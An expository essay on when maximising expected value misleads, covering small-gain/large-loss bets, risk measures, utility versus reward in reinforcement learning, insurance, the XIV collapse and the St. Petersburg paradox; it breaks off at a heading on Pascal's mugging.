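# When maximising expected value misleads: small gains, high stakes and the choice of decision criterion

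## Expected value as a rule for choosing

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The expected-value criterion is the rule of choosing the option with the highest expected value. Blaise Pascal proposed an early form of it in his letters to Pierre Fermat in 1654, and most computer programs that learn by trial and error now aim to follow some version of it. It works well for many everyday decisions, but in some cases, including some known for centuries, following it means making a choice that hardly anyone would make.

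One such case is a bet that pays 10 dollars with probability 0.999 and costs the player 9,000 dollars with probability 0.001. Its expected value is

0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 9,000 = 9.99 − 9.00 = +0.99 dollars.

Declining has an expected value of zero, so anyone who applies the criterion to money takes the bet. Most people would probably refuse it. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) asked 72 respondents to choose between a certain loss of 5 Israeli pounds and a 0.001 chance of losing 5,000. Both options have an expected value of −5, and 83% took the sure loss. The choices were hypothetical, and the median family's net income at the time was about 3,000 pounds a month. The result makes refusal of the 9,000-dollar bet likely but does not prove it, because the respondents did not have to give up an expected gain to be safe.

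The fact that most people refuse a gamble does not show that refusing is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* makes this point about expected utility, a closely related criterion, whose failure to predict what people choose does not settle what they should choose.

### Gambles, spread and attitudes to risk

A gamble, or lottery, is an option whose outcomes have known probabilities. Morton's *Great expectations* uses a coin toss that wins 200 dollars on heads and loses 100 on tails. Its expected value is ½ × 200 − ½ × 100 = 50 dollars. In general, if outcome *x*ᵢ has probability *p*ᵢ, the expected value is Σ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. Despite its name, the expected value need not be an amount the gamble can pay, as no single toss of Morton's coin pays 50 dollars.

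An average doesn't show how gains and losses are distributed. Morton also describes a stranger outside a bar who charges 100 dollars for a one-in-six chance of winning 1,000. Players gain about 67 dollars on average, but five in six lose their 100 dollars. With the 9,000-dollar bet, 999 players in 1,000 gain money, and all the harm falls on the remaining one.

Variance, the usual measure of how widely outcomes spread, is the probability-weighted average of each outcome's squared distance from the expected value. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, compares 100 dollars for certain with an even chance of 50 or 150 dollars. Both have an expected value of 100 dollars, but the certain sum has a variance of 0 and the gamble a variance of 50² = 2,500. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is measured in dollars. It is 50 dollars for Buchak's gamble and about 285 dollars for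 the 9,000-dollar bet, whose expected value is less than one dollar.

Other measures of risk can reverse the ranking that variance gives. Law (2005), in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, compares two actions that both average 100. One pays 300 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 50. The other has four outcomes: 210 and 190, with probability 0.2 each, and two worth 33.3, with probability 0.3 each. Law counts the two-outcome action as less risky, partly because its effects are easier to predict, even though its variance is 10,000 and the other's is roughly 6,700.

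A decision-maker who values gambles at exactly their expected value is risk-neutral. Someone who values them lower is risk-averse, and someone who values them higher is risk-seeking. In Buchak's example, most people would be risk-averse and take a sure 100 dollars over an even chance of 50 or 150, and she notes that they do not seem irrational for it. But attitudes to risk vary with the kind of gamble. When Kahneman and Tversky offered people either 5 for certain or a 0.001 chance of winning 5,000, 72% chose the gamble. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) reports consistent risk-seeking in choices of this kind, and also when people must choose between a sure loss and a substantial probability of a larger one.

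The certainty equivalent measures such attitudes. It is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. A 50% chance of 1,000 has an expected value of 500, but Kahneman and Tversky put its certainty equivalent between 300 and 400 for most people. Someone who turns down the 9,000-dollar bet has a negative certainty equivalent for it and would pay to get rid of it if forced to hold it.

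### Why the average is attractive

Given how easily one can make the criterion look foolish, it is worth being clear about why anyone adopts it.

Maximising expected value takes every possible outcome of an act into account. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives this as an initial argument for averaging: a sound rule should consider more than the best, worst or likeliest outcome, and should give more weight to the more probable ones. The simpler rules do this badly. A person who looks only at the worst outcome refuses the 9,000-dollar bet, and would still refuse it if the chance of loss were one in a billion. A person who picks whatever will probably turn out best accepts the bet, but would also accept a gamble Morton describes, which pays 1,000 dollars in 999 cases out of 1,000 and kills the player in the other.

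Expected value is also easy to compute, with one multiplication per outcome and a sum at the end. It is fairly robust to error, because a mistake in a probability produces only a proportional mistake in the valuation. Morton gives the example of a coin that pays 1 dollar on heads. If the player believes the chance of heads is 0.5 and it is really 0.7, the player values the gamble at 50 cents when it is worth 70.

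Expected value is also additive. The expected value of several gambles together is the sum of their separate expected values, whether or not the gambles influence one another. Ten of the 9,000-dollar bets are therefore worth 9.90 dollars on average, even if their losses tend to occur together. So a company that cares only about its average profit can let each department evaluate its own projects and add up the results. Most other summaries of a gamble lack this property. Variances, for instance, add up only if the gambles are uncorrelated.

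Players can also use the criterion to divide the pot when a game stops early, which is the problem Pascal and Fermat were discussing. Suppose the pot is 100 dollars and each player has an even chance of winning each round. Anna needs one more round to win, and Ben needs two. If they played on, Anna would have a ½ chance of winning the whole 100 in the next round and a ½ chance of drawing level, in which case her share would be 50. Her expected value is ½ × 100 + ½ × 50 = 75, so she takes 75 dollars and Ben takes 25. As Buchak explains, a player who values the game at its expectation is indifferent between leaving with that share and playing on.

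The most familiar defence of maximising expected value appeals to the long run. If someone could take Morton's coin toss (win 200 dollars, lose 100) over and over, they would gain about 50 dollars per toss on average, because the law of large numbers pulls the share of heads towards one half. A player who took a sure 30 dollars each time would end up with less. Morton adds that one can make the same argument without repetition by imagining a vast number of duplicates of the player, each tossing once, who gain 50 dollars each on average. But half of those duplicates lose 100 dollars. Real people also make a limited number of choices, some of which can end the series through death or bankruptcy, so how much the long run can justify in a single choice is open to dispute.

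### Known and unknown probabilities

Calculating expected value requires a probability for each outcome. Economists distinguish decisions under risk, where the decision-maker knows these probabilities, from decisions under uncertainty, where they are not available. The University of Hong Kong's *Strategic reasoning*, a set of teaching pages, gives the example of an investor who must invest 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 or 1,000 dollars before learning whether the market will be strong, fair or poor. Even without probabilities, the investor can calculate how far each sum would fall short of the best choice in each market. The largest shortfall is 350 dollars for the 8,000-dollar investment and 400, 600 and 700 dollars for the successively smaller ones. An investor who wants to minimise the largest possible shortfall, or regret, therefore invests 8,000 dollars. The same pages use expected value only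 once the outcomes have specific probabilities.

Most of the classic cases against maximising expected value involve risk, where the probabilities are known. Kahneman and Tversky restricted their problems to standard, stated probabilities and assumed that respondents took the numbers at face value. This makes the objections clearer, because a person who refuses the 9,000-dollar bet is not doubting the odds.

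In practice people do doubt the odds, and such doubts matter more when the stakes are high. If *p* is the chance of losing, the bet is worth 10 − 9,010*p* dollars, which is zero at *p* = 1/901. Maximising expected value therefore means taking the bet if the chance of losing is one in 1,000 but refusing it at one in 900, and at one in 500 the expected loss is about 8 dollars. Morton's point about proportional errors still holds, but here any error in the probability is multiplied by 9,010 dollars.

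Leonard Savage offered a way to use expected value when the odds are not given. His example, which Buchak retells, is a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette without knowing whether it is rotten. Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences among such acts satisfy certain axioms, those preferences determine a set of probabilities and values, and the person chooses as if using them to maximise expected value. The calculation is the same as with known odds, but the long-run defence applies only partly, because these probabilities are the person's opinions, while the average result of a long series of bets depends on the real frequencies.

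### Money, utility and reward

So far the expected values have been averages of money. Buchak's simplest example for doubting that money is the right thing to average is a person's last dollar. An even chance of two dollars or nothing has the same expected value as keeping the dollar, but nobody should take the gamble if losing means going hungry. Daniel Bernoulli, in 1738, and Gabriel Cramer independently concluded that one should instead average the *utility* of wealth, a number for how good the outcome is for the person concerned. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later showed how to derive such numbers from a person's choices among gambles, provided the choices obey a set of axioms. Like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, the utility scale has no natural zero or unit.

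*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example in which using utility instead of money changes the choice. A person can take 100 pounds for certain or enter a lottery with a 20% chance of 1,000 pounds and otherwise nothing. The lottery has the higher expected monetary value, at 200 pounds. But suppose the person assigns utility 0 to nothing, 1 to 100 pounds and 4 to 1,000 pounds. The lottery's expected utility is then 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, less than the 1 of the certain sum, so the person takes the 100 pounds. This choice is risk-averse with respect to money, but it still maximises expected utility.

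Machine learning uses a different quantity, reward, which is the number a program receives after each action and tries to accumulate. Somebody has to decide what earns it. Suppose a program must choose between the lottery and the sure 100 pounds. If its designer gives it one point per pound, it takes the lottery, which has an expected reward of 200 points against 100. If the designer gives it one point for any payout at all, it takes the sure sum, for an expected reward of 1 point against 0.2. Neither scheme necessarily matches what the owner of the money wants. *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that in many cases the reward function is not known in advance, and that even human experts can find it burdensome to provide one.

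Writers often fail to distinguish the three quantities. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) treats the function behind an agent's expected reward as the agent's utility function, then gives an example in dollars, in which the rational choice is a 50% chance of 100 dollars over a certain 10. The treatise adds the necessary condition, "assuming monetary value defines utility". That assumption fails for somebody who needs exactly 10 dollars to get home tonight. An objection to maximising expected money may therefore not apply to maximising expected utility, while a program that maximises expected reward is risk-neutral in whatever units its designer chose.

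### Agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. At each step the agent is in some *state*, takes an *action*, receives a *reward* and arrives in a new state. A *policy* is a rule that tells it which action to take in each state. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that matters. For example, an agent can follow a policy of quitting after the first big loss only if the state records that loss.

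The 9,000-dollar bet becomes a small Markov decision process if an agent faces it on three successive days and chooses each day whether to take or decline it, with dollars as the reward. The *return* is the total reward collected in one run, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.9, an agent that takes the bet every day and always wins has a return of 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. If it loses only on the second day, the return is 10 − 8,100 + 8.1 = −8,081.9. The return is therefore random, and the agent maximises its average, which is 0.99 + 0.891 + 0.8019, or about 2.68, for the policy of always taking the bet and 0 for always declining. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define "return" as the expected sum, whereas Law uses the word for the sum itself, which is more useful when the spread matters.

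The standard aim is to find the policy π that maximises E_π[Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ], where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ is the discount factor. García and Fernández call this the risk-neutral criterion because it depends only on the mean of the distribution, not on its variance or any other feature. Part of its appeal is that averages add. The value of a state is the expected reward of the next step plus the expected discounted value of the state that follows, so one can solve a long problem piece by piece. The agent usually starts without knowing the probabilities and must estimate these values from experience, so its position is closer to that of the cook with the egg than to that of the player with the stated odds.

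Reinforcement learning researchers have long known that maximising the average outcome is a choice, and can be a bad one. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value "can be treacherous" as a criterion, and complained that most of his colleagues had not concerned themselves with the matter, although decision theorists had proposed many alternatives. He proposed that the agent guard against the worst case instead. Work on risk has grown considerably since then, but expected value remains the default. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, describe classical methods as maximising the expected outcome without regard to risk. Replacing the average can also make proofs harder. *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) needed a different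 proof that two risk-averse learning algorithms settle on the best policy, because the operator that updates their estimates may not be a contraction, meaning it may not bring successive estimates steadily closer together.

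## Small gains bought with a high stake

The 9,000-dollar bet is one of a family of gambles. In each of them the player will probably win a small amount *G*, has a small probability *p* of losing a much larger amount *L*, and still comes out ahead on average. The expected value is

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* = *G* − *p*(*G* + *L*),

which is positive as long as *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). This fraction is the break-even loss probability. For the 9,000-dollar bet it is 1/901, as before, or about 0.00111, so the bet stops being favourable once the true chance of loss is about 11% higher than the stated 0.001. If the true chance is 0.0012, the expected value falls from +0.99 dollars to about −0.81. A player would struggle to notice such an error, since 1,000 plays produce one loss on average at the stated probability and 1.2 at the higher one.

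The stake can grow enormously without changing the expected value. In each of the bets below, the player either wins 10 dollars or loses the stake, and the expected value is 99 cents.

| Chance of loss | Loss (dollars) | Break-even chance of loss | Standard deviation (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 80.10 | 1 in 9.01 | 27 |
| 1 in 100 | 891 | 1 in 90.1 | 90 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 1 in 901 | 285 |
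| 1 in 10,000 | 90,090 | 1 in 9,010 | 901 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 900,990 | 1 in 90,100 | 2,849 |

Someone who cares only about expected value is indifferent between all five bets, although losing the first costs about as much as a restaurant meal and losing the last about as much as a house. The margin for error is also 11% in every row, but a chance of 1 in 100,000 is much harder to estimate that accurately than a chance of 1 in 10.

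*Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a survey of how engineers handle risk in machines that act on their own, treats outcomes as costs. It lists features other than the mean that a designer might care about, such as a smaller variance or a smaller average among the highest costs. Another is the upper semideviation, the average amount by which the cost exceeds its mean, counting costs below the mean as zero excess. For the 9,000-dollar bet this is about 9 dollars, roughly nine times the expected gain. But it is 8.11 dollars for the first bet in the table and 9.01 for the last, so a designer who switched to this measure would still see almost no difference between risking 9,000 dollars and risking 900,990.

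### Heger's two policies

The same trade-off occurs in reinforcement learning. García and Fernández reproduce an example from Heger's 1994 paper, a Markov decision process with three states and a choice of two policies, π and μ. The expected return is 311 + 2γ under π and 310 + 2γ under μ. The worst possible return is 44 + 2γ under π and 310 + 2γ under μ. Since μ's worst return equals its average, μ must yield that amount every time. The term 2γ, a reward of 2 discounted by one step, is in all four figures and so doesn't affect the comparison. An agent that maximises expected return therefore chooses π, which raises its average return by 1 but could leave it 266 worse off than under μ.

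Whether π resembles the 9,000-dollar bet depends on how often it goes wrong, which the mean and the worst case do not determine. Suppose for simplicity that π has only two outcomes, a good one and a bad one, and that the bad one has probability *q*. For the mean to be 311 + 2γ, the good outcome must beat μ by 1 + 267*q*/(1 − *q*) units. With *q* = 0.01, the agent gains about 3.7 units in 99 cases out of 100 and falls 266 short in the other, which is the pattern described above. With *q* = 0.5, it is equally likely to gain 268 or fall the same 266 short. That is close to an even bet for large sums, which a person might refuse for different reasons.

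Heger describes the agent's task as keeping its total discounted cost low. In those terms, an agent with a policy like π risks a very large cost in exchange for a slightly lower average cost. García and Fernández add that a policy that is optimal on average may perform poorly in some runs, and that maximising long-term reward does not necessarily avoid rare, large negative outcomes.

The agent in this example never strictly loses anything, because even its worst return is positive, but that return is less than it could have had for certain. The *L* in the formula should therefore be measured against the alternative the agent gives up. For the 9,000-dollar bet, the alternative is to decline, which leaves the player with the same amount of money as before.

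### What the player can afford to lose

How bad a loss is depends on what remains afterwards. Decision analysts illustrate this with two lottery tickets. The first gives equal chances of winning 10 dollars or losing 5, so its expected value is 2.50 dollars, and most people would pay up to about that much for it. The second multiplies every amount by 10,000, giving equal chances of winning 100,000 dollars or losing 50,000. Its expected value is 25,000 dollars, but most people would not pay nearly that much for it. Someone who did would have equal chances of ending up 75,000 dollars richer or poorer.

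With both tickets, the loss is as likely as the gain and half as large, unlike in the 9,000-dollar bet. The comparison is more useful because the tickets differ only in scale. A few losses of 5 dollars hardly matter, but a few losses of 50,000 would leave most people without the money to continue, so they could not rely on later wins to recover their losses. *Risk Aversion*, a teaching text from New York University's Stern School of Business, similarly describes people who take risks on small bets but become more cautious when the economic consequences are larger. It adds that a person's willingness to take risks can change with age, wealth and having a family.

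Losing the 9,000-dollar bet would take 90 per cent of the savings of a person who has 10,000 dollars, but only 0.1 per cent of the savings of a person who has 9 million. The expected value of the bet is 99 cents for both of them, so nobody can tell from *G*, *L* and *p* alone whether the bet is reasonable.

The effect of wealth reverses when the player is too poor to cover the loss. Suppose the player owns 500 dollars and cannot be made to pay more than that. The expected value of the bet then rises to 9.99 − 0.50 = 9.49 dollars, because the other side bears the remaining 8,500 dollars if the loss occurs. The owners of a company with limited liability are in a similar position when it takes on a risk larger than its assets. A player who maximises only their own expected value may therefore take bets that are bad for everyone concerned, taken as a group.

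Bernoulli proposed averaging utility instead of money, which takes a person's wealth into account. Someone with 10,000 dollars can then give a loss of 9,000 far more than 900 times the weight of a gain of 10, and so refuse the bet. *An Overview of Methods for Applied Decision Analysis* (Kirkwood, 1992) describes utility functions as a practical and conceptually sound way to model attitudes to risk.

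### Insurance as the bet in reverse

Someone who buys insurance accepts a small, certain loss to avoid a large, unlikely one. Suppose a boat worth 9,010 dollars has a one-in-1,000 chance of being lost during the year, and an insurer offers to cover the loss for a premium of 10 dollars. The owner's expected loss without insurance is 9.01 dollars, so the policy costs the owner 99 cents on average. The owner is paying the insurer to take the 9,000-dollar bet, in which the insurer keeps the 10 dollars with probability 0.999 and, with probability 0.001, pays out 9,010 dollars and loses 9,000 after counting the premium.

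EconPort, an economics teaching site, gives the standard explanation of why owners buy insurance and insurers sell it. The buyer is risk-averse and the insurer is risk-neutral, and the insurer profits because its premiums exceed the expected losses. An owner who applied the expected-value criterion to money would never buy a policy on those terms.

Unlike Kahneman and Tversky's respondents, insurance buyers give up money on average to be safe, so their behaviour is better evidence about the 9,000-dollar bet. But many have no choice, because lenders often require insurance for a house and the law often requires it for a car. Buyers also rarely know the odds. If an owner wrongly believes that the boat has a one-in-500 chance of being lost, the expected loss seems to be 18.02 dollars, and a 10-dollar premium seems worth paying on expected value alone.

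Public bodies seem to be cautious about such losses too. *Optimal Stochastic Dynamic Scheduling for Managing Community Recovery from Natural Hazards* (2018) deals with the order in which to repair a community's infrastructure after a disaster. It cites research showing that most decision-makers are not risk-neutral towards unlikely threats, and it describes risk-averse policymakers as worrying more about extreme outcomes than about expected ones. This is a little surprising if caution depends on wealth, because a government can usually absorb a loss more easily than a household can. One explanation is that a disaster strikes many people in the same place at once, so a loss that is small compared with the national budget can still ruin a town.

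A firm can also protect itself without buying insurance. An electric utility planning a transmission line may have to choose between a thin conductor, which is cheap to install but wastes more power as heat, and a thick one, which costs more at first but wastes less. If the utility generates its power from oil, the cost of the waste depends on the future price of oil, which nobody can predict. One solution is to install the thin conductor on towers strong enough to carry the thick one. The stronger towers cost extra, but they let the utility switch conductors without rebuilding the line if oil becomes expensive. Unlike the boat owner, the utility may even save money on average by taking this precaution.

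The insurer is comfortable with a bet that the boat owner pays to avoid, partly because it has reserves and partly because it sells many policies. With a million policies like the boat owner's, it collects 10 million dollars in premiums and pays about 9.01 million in claims in an average year, leaving 990,000. If the losses are independent, actual claims will usually be close to that average. If a single storm would sink every boat, the insurer is in the same position as a single player, but with a stake a million times larger. Its average profit is still 990,000 dollars, but it now has a one-in-1,000 chance of owing 9.01 billion dollars with only 10 million in premiums to pay it.

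### A note that gained steadily and then collapsed

Investors can take the insurer's side of such a bet without selling policies. One well-known way was to buy XIV, an exchange-traded note that Credit Suisse issued in 2010. An exchange-traded note is bank debt whose value follows an index and which investors can trade like a share. XIV moved in the opposite direction to futures on the VIX, a measure of the volatility traders expect in the American stock market. Its holders tended to make money while markets stayed calm, much as an insurer collects premiums in years without storms, and the note nearly tripled in value in 2017.

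On 5 February 2018 the VIX rose from about 17 to about 37, its largest one-day percentage rise until then. XIV lost about 96% of its value within the day, and Credit Suisse redeemed the note later that month. An investor whose money had tripled before the collapse was left with about 12% of the original sum.

Like the 9,000-dollar bet, XIV offered frequent gains and a rare loss large enough to wipe them out. It is much harder to tell whether XIV's expected value was positive, because a single collapse does not show how likely that collapse was, and the note's prices up to the end of January 2018 included no day like it. The damage also depended on how much of their savings investors had put in. Holders could lose no more than they had invested, so someone who had invested 2% of their savings lost at most that 2%, while the same percentage fall ruined someone who had invested everything.

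### The case for taking the bet

A defender of the expected-value criterion can accept all of this and still recommend the 9,000-dollar bet to many players. If 9,000 dollars is trivial to the player, the spread of outcomes is trivial too, and refusing the bet gives up 99 cents for no benefit. A person with 9 million dollars who insures every boat, bicycle and telephone loses money on average to avoid losses they would hardly notice.

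The argument is stronger still for large companies, because they divide their losses among many owners. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, asks how willing a company should be to take risks if it is to reflect its shareholders' preferences. He uses the shareholders' attitudes to risk to set bounds on the company's risk tolerance and certainty equivalents, rather than assuming that the company has a utility function of its own. If 100,000 people own equal parts of a company, a loss of 9,000 dollars costs each of them nine cents, and a loss of 9 million costs each of them 90 dollars. A manager who turned down a favourable bet of that size out of personal caution would be serving them badly. The manager and the staff are more exposed than the owners, since they may lose their jobs if the bet goes wrong.

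For players who cannot easily absorb the loss, the defender has another argument. People who find the bet absurd have usually underestimated how bad losing would be. Losing 9,000 dollars may also mean taking out an expensive loan or missing the rent. With a loss probability of 0.001, the expected value reaches zero when the total loss is 9,990 dollars. If the further consequences are as bad as losing another 1,000 dollars, a player who counts them will refuse the bet even when using the expected-value criterion. On this view, the criterion is sound, and the figure of 9,000 dollars understates the loss.

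This also works for learning agents, at least when their designers make the penalty large enough. García and Fernández give the example of a helicopter control task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition. The competition ranked agents only by total reward, but crashes carried very large negative rewards, so García and Fernández reason that the winner must also have reduced crashes.

Setting a penalty to reflect the harm an outcome does is different from raising it until the agent makes the choice the designer wants. In Heger's example, suppose the designer wants the agent to choose the safe policy μ, and so adds a penalty *c* to the bad outcome of π, which has probability *q*. The penalty lowers the expected return of π by *qc*. That return is otherwise 1 higher than the return of μ, so *c* has to be larger than 1/*q* to change the agent's choice. If the bad outcome has a probability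 of 0.01, a penalty just over 100 is enough. If the probability is 0.0001, the penalty has to exceed 10,000, although the outcome is no worse than before. A designer who keeps adjusting the penalty in this way is no longer measuring harm and is using the reward to impose a choice made on other grounds.

The defence therefore covers players who can easily absorb the loss or who share it widely, if they know the odds well and have counted the harm to other people. It also covers players for whom the loss is serious but who have counted all its consequences. It is less convincing when losing ends everything that would have followed. Law points out that a reinforcement learning agent normally learns over many "reincarnations", starting afresh after each fatal mistake, and that real life rarely allows this. Unlike a simulated robot, a robot sent to collect data on an unexplored planet cannot start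 again after a crash. Its designers could in principle put a value on losing the whole mission, but they would have to include everything the robot might still have discovered.

A person may count every consequence, agree that losing the bet is exactly as bad as losing 9,000 dollars, trust the odds, and know that the average gain is 99 cents, yet still refuse because of the one chance in 1,000 of losing. This person and a defender of maximising expected value disagree about whether the average is the only thing that should count, and correcting the price or the probability will not settle that.

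## Enormous prizes at tiny probabilities

When a bet's unlikely outcome is a prize, rather than a loss as in the 9,000-dollar bet, maximising expected value can mean paying far too much for a chance at the prize. In the best-known example, the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss *n*, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars, which is 2 dollars on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on.

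The chance that the first heads comes on toss *n* is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length of the game adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = 1 dollar to the expected value:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum grows without limit, so anyone who maximises expected money should pay any price to play once. But half of all games pay 2 dollars, and three quarters pay at most 4. Someone who pays 1,000 dollars to play will lose money 511 times out of 512.

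Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Utility-Based Planning*, estimate that most people offer about $10 to play the St. Petersburg game. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* repeats the philosopher Ian Hacking's estimate that few people would pay even $25. Both estimates are informal, but both are far below the game's infinite expected value.

### Letters about a coin

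Nicolaus Bernoulli, a mathematician in Basel, posed the problem in 1713 in a letter to Pierre Rémond de Montmort, who had written a book on games of chance. In his version, a player throws a die until it shows a six, and the prize starts at one coin and doubles with each extra throw. The letters appear in English in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (Bernoulli, 2013). Montmort replied that the problem was not difficult, but three years later he was still asking for more time. By then Nicolaus had concluded that the fair value of a gamble is not always its average payout, and that very unlikely outcomes should be ignored.

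In 1728 Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin and used prizes half as large as those in the modern game. He suggested that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. If amounts above 2²⁴ coins (about 17 million) are worth no more to the player than 2²⁴ coins, the game is worth 13 coins. If the value of money is instead proportional to the square root of the amount, the game is worth about 2.9 coins.

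Nicolaus thought people refuse to pay 20 coins because they feel practically certain to lose, not because one vast fortune is as good as another. But he admitted that nobody can say exactly when a probability becomes small enough to ignore, since a chance of 1 in 100 is hardly more negligible than 1 in 99. Cramer answered that he could at least ask himself how much wealth would be enough for him, but could never determine the point at which a probability becomes zero. Philosophers still disagree along much the same lines.

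### Logarithmic utility

The game takes its name from the journal of the St. Petersburg academy, where Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published his own answer in 1738. His paper, translated as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), begins with a poor man whose lottery ticket gives him an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Bernoulli thought the man would be wise to sell it for 9,000 ducats and a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price, so the value of a gamble depends on the wealth of the person who holds it.

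Bernoulli assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to a person's existing wealth. An extra dollar then adds twice as much utility for someone with 1,000 dollars as for someone with 2,000. In symbols, d*u* = *b* d*x*/*x*, where *u* is utility, *x* is wealth and *b* is a constant. Adding up these small gains makes utility a logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility.

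A person with wealth *w* should then pay at most the price *c* that solves

log *w* = Σ (1/2ⁿ) log(*w* − *c* + 2ⁿ).

The left side is the utility of declining, and the right side is the expected utility of paying *c* and playing.

| Wealth (dollars) | Highest price (dollars) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.97 |
| 100 | 7.79 |
| 1,000 | 10.95 |
| 10,000 | 14.24 |
| 100,000 | 17.55 |

Prizes much smaller than the player's wealth count at almost their full monetary value, so each adds nearly a dollar to the price, while much larger prizes add little. For a wealthy player, the price is therefore close to log₂ *w* + 0.94, and it rises by about 3.30 dollars each time wealth grows tenfold. A player would need about 17 million dollars to be willing to pay Hacking's 25 dollars. Koenig and Simmons think such prices are in the right range, but do not claim that people actually have this utility function.

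Bernoulli also used his formula to work out who should buy insurance. A merchant named Caius is shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles from Amsterdam to St. Petersburg, a route on which five ships in a hundred sink, and insurance costs 800 rubles. The expected loss is only 500 rubles, but Bernoulli calculates that Caius should insure if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and that the insurer should have at least 14,243 rubles to take on the risk. Similarly, a person with logarithmic utility should refuse the 9,000-dollar bet unless they own more than about 47,000 dollars.

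Nicolaus Bernoulli called his cousin's theory ingenious but thought it answered a different question. He explained in a letter of 1732 that he wanted to know what one player owes another for a fair game, not how much pleasure each would get from winning. The table gives a different price for every level of wealth, so it cannot settle a dispute between a rich player and a poor one.

### Prizes that outgrow the utility function

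Logarithmic utility gives the game a finite price only because the prizes grow slowly enough. If the game instead pays 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ dollars when the first head comes on toss n, the prizes for the first five values of n are 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and about 4.3 billion dollars. Their base-2 logarithms are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the same numbers as the prizes in the original game. The expected utility is therefore infinite, and a person with logarithmic utility should pay any price that does not leave them with nothing. With Cramer's square-root utility, prizes of 4ⁿ dollars are enough to make the expected utility infinite.

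The economist Karl Menger showed in 1934 that for any utility function that rises without limit, some game has infinite expected utility. However slowly the function rises, some prize has a utility of at least 2, another at least 4, another at least 8, and so on. A game that offers these prizes with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on is such a game. According to HET Website's *Bernoulli and the St. Petersburg Paradox*, Menger concluded that utility must have an upper bound. If no outcome has a utility above some number *B*, no gamble can have an expected utility above *B*.

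An upper bound on utility has odd effects near the top of the scale. Take the utility function *u*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1,000,000), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. If *x* is wealth in dollars, a person with 999 million dollars has a utility of 0.999 and would not exchange it for a 99.8% chance of any sum of money, however large. That may be reasonable, since few people could think of a use for more. But if *x* is the number of lives saved, a person with the same function would rather save 999 million people for certain than take a 99.8% chance of saving eight billion.

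### Limited funds and negligible chances

A more practical answer is that nobody could pay the larger prizes. If the bank has 2²⁰ dollars, or about 1.05 million, the first 20 tosses each contribute 1 dollar to the expected value. The game lasts longer than 20 tosses with probability 1/2²⁰ and then pays all 2²⁰ dollars, which adds 1 dollar and brings the expected value to 21 dollars. If the bank has 2⁴⁰ dollars, or about 1.1 trillion, the expected value rises only to 41 dollars.

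Limited funds explain why nobody should pay a fortune to play with a real bank, but they don't remove every objection to the expected-value criterion. With the smaller bank, a person who maximises expected money would still pay 20 dollars for a game in which they lose money 15 times out of 16. More than half the expected value comes from games that last beyond the tenth toss, which happens once in 1,024. The argument from limited funds also works only if the player is certain that the bank's funds are limited. Hájek and Smithson, cited in the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, point out that any chance that the bank can pay, however small, makes the expected value infinite again. The prizes could also be something no bank has to fund, such as days in heaven.

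The naturalist Buffon took up Nicolaus's idea in 1777 and proposed a specific threshold. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 ignores the chance of dying within the next 24 hours, which mortality tables put at about 1 in 10,000, so people can reasonably ignore any chance that small. In the St. Petersburg game, this removes every prize from the 14th toss onwards, and the expected value falls to 13 dollars. But men of 56 could be wrong to ignore that risk.

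The result also depends on how the player groups the outcomes. The probability that the first heads comes on toss 14 is 1/16,384, and every later toss is less likely still, so each of these outcomes falls below Buffon's threshold. But the chance that the game lasts at least 14 tosses is 1/8,192, which is above it. A player who treats "14 tosses or more" as a single outcome therefore has to count it, and its contribution to the expected value is infinite. The encyclopedia gives an even simpler case, a shuffled pack of cards. Each possible order has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, so someone who ignored every outcome that unlikely would have none left.

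Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a version that avoids this problem. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at each end, except to break ties. A prize belongs to the upper extreme if the chance of winning that much *or more* is below the threshold, so it makes no difference how the player divides up the outcomes. With Buffon's threshold, the St. Petersburg game is worth about 14 dollars. The version still has a sharp cut-off. A chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating a single life, even if the two probabilities differ by only a few trillionths of a per cent.

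### Pascal's mugging

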